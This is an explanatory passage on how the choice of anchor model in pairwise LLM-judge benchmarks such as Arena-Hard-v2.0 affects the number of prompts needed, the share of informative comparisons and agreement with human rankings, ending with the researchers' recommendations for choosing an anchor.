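A strong anchor wastes comparisons. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, and those results contain no information about how the others compare. Under the curvature formula, a comparison between equal models contributes 0.25 to the log-likelihood's curvature, but one that the anchor wins 90% of the time contributes 0.09, so an evaluator with the stronger anchor needs about 2.8 times as many comparisons for the same standard error.

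Don-Yehiya and colleagues called a prompt informative for two models if the models had different results against the anchor. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the anchor and 61% with o3 Mini, the best anchor by this measure. The researchers calculated that if the better model comes out ahead on 55% of informative prompts, a benchmark needs 617 informative prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting that it is better. That means 1,012 prompts in total with o3 Mini as the anchor and 1,372 with o3. Arena-Hard-v2.0 has 750, so it is too small to reliably tell apart models this close with either anchor.

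A better anchor brings the ranking closer to the one the judge would produce by comparing every pair, but the judge may still disagree with people. Across all the anchors, the average correlation was 0.90 with DeepSeek-v3's full ranking and 0.48 with the human ranking on Arena, which correspond to about 11 and 60 reversed pairs. Part of the disagreement may come from the prompts, since the benchmark uses hard questions and creative writing while Arena's scores cover everything its visitors ask. Changing the anchor did not close the gap. The highest correlation with the human ranking was 0.58, using Qwen3 32B, and the lowest was 0.32, again using o3.

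Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend against using a separate anchor when comparing three or fewer models. For more than three, they recommend choosing an anchor from the middle of the ranking and reporting how many of its comparisons were informative.
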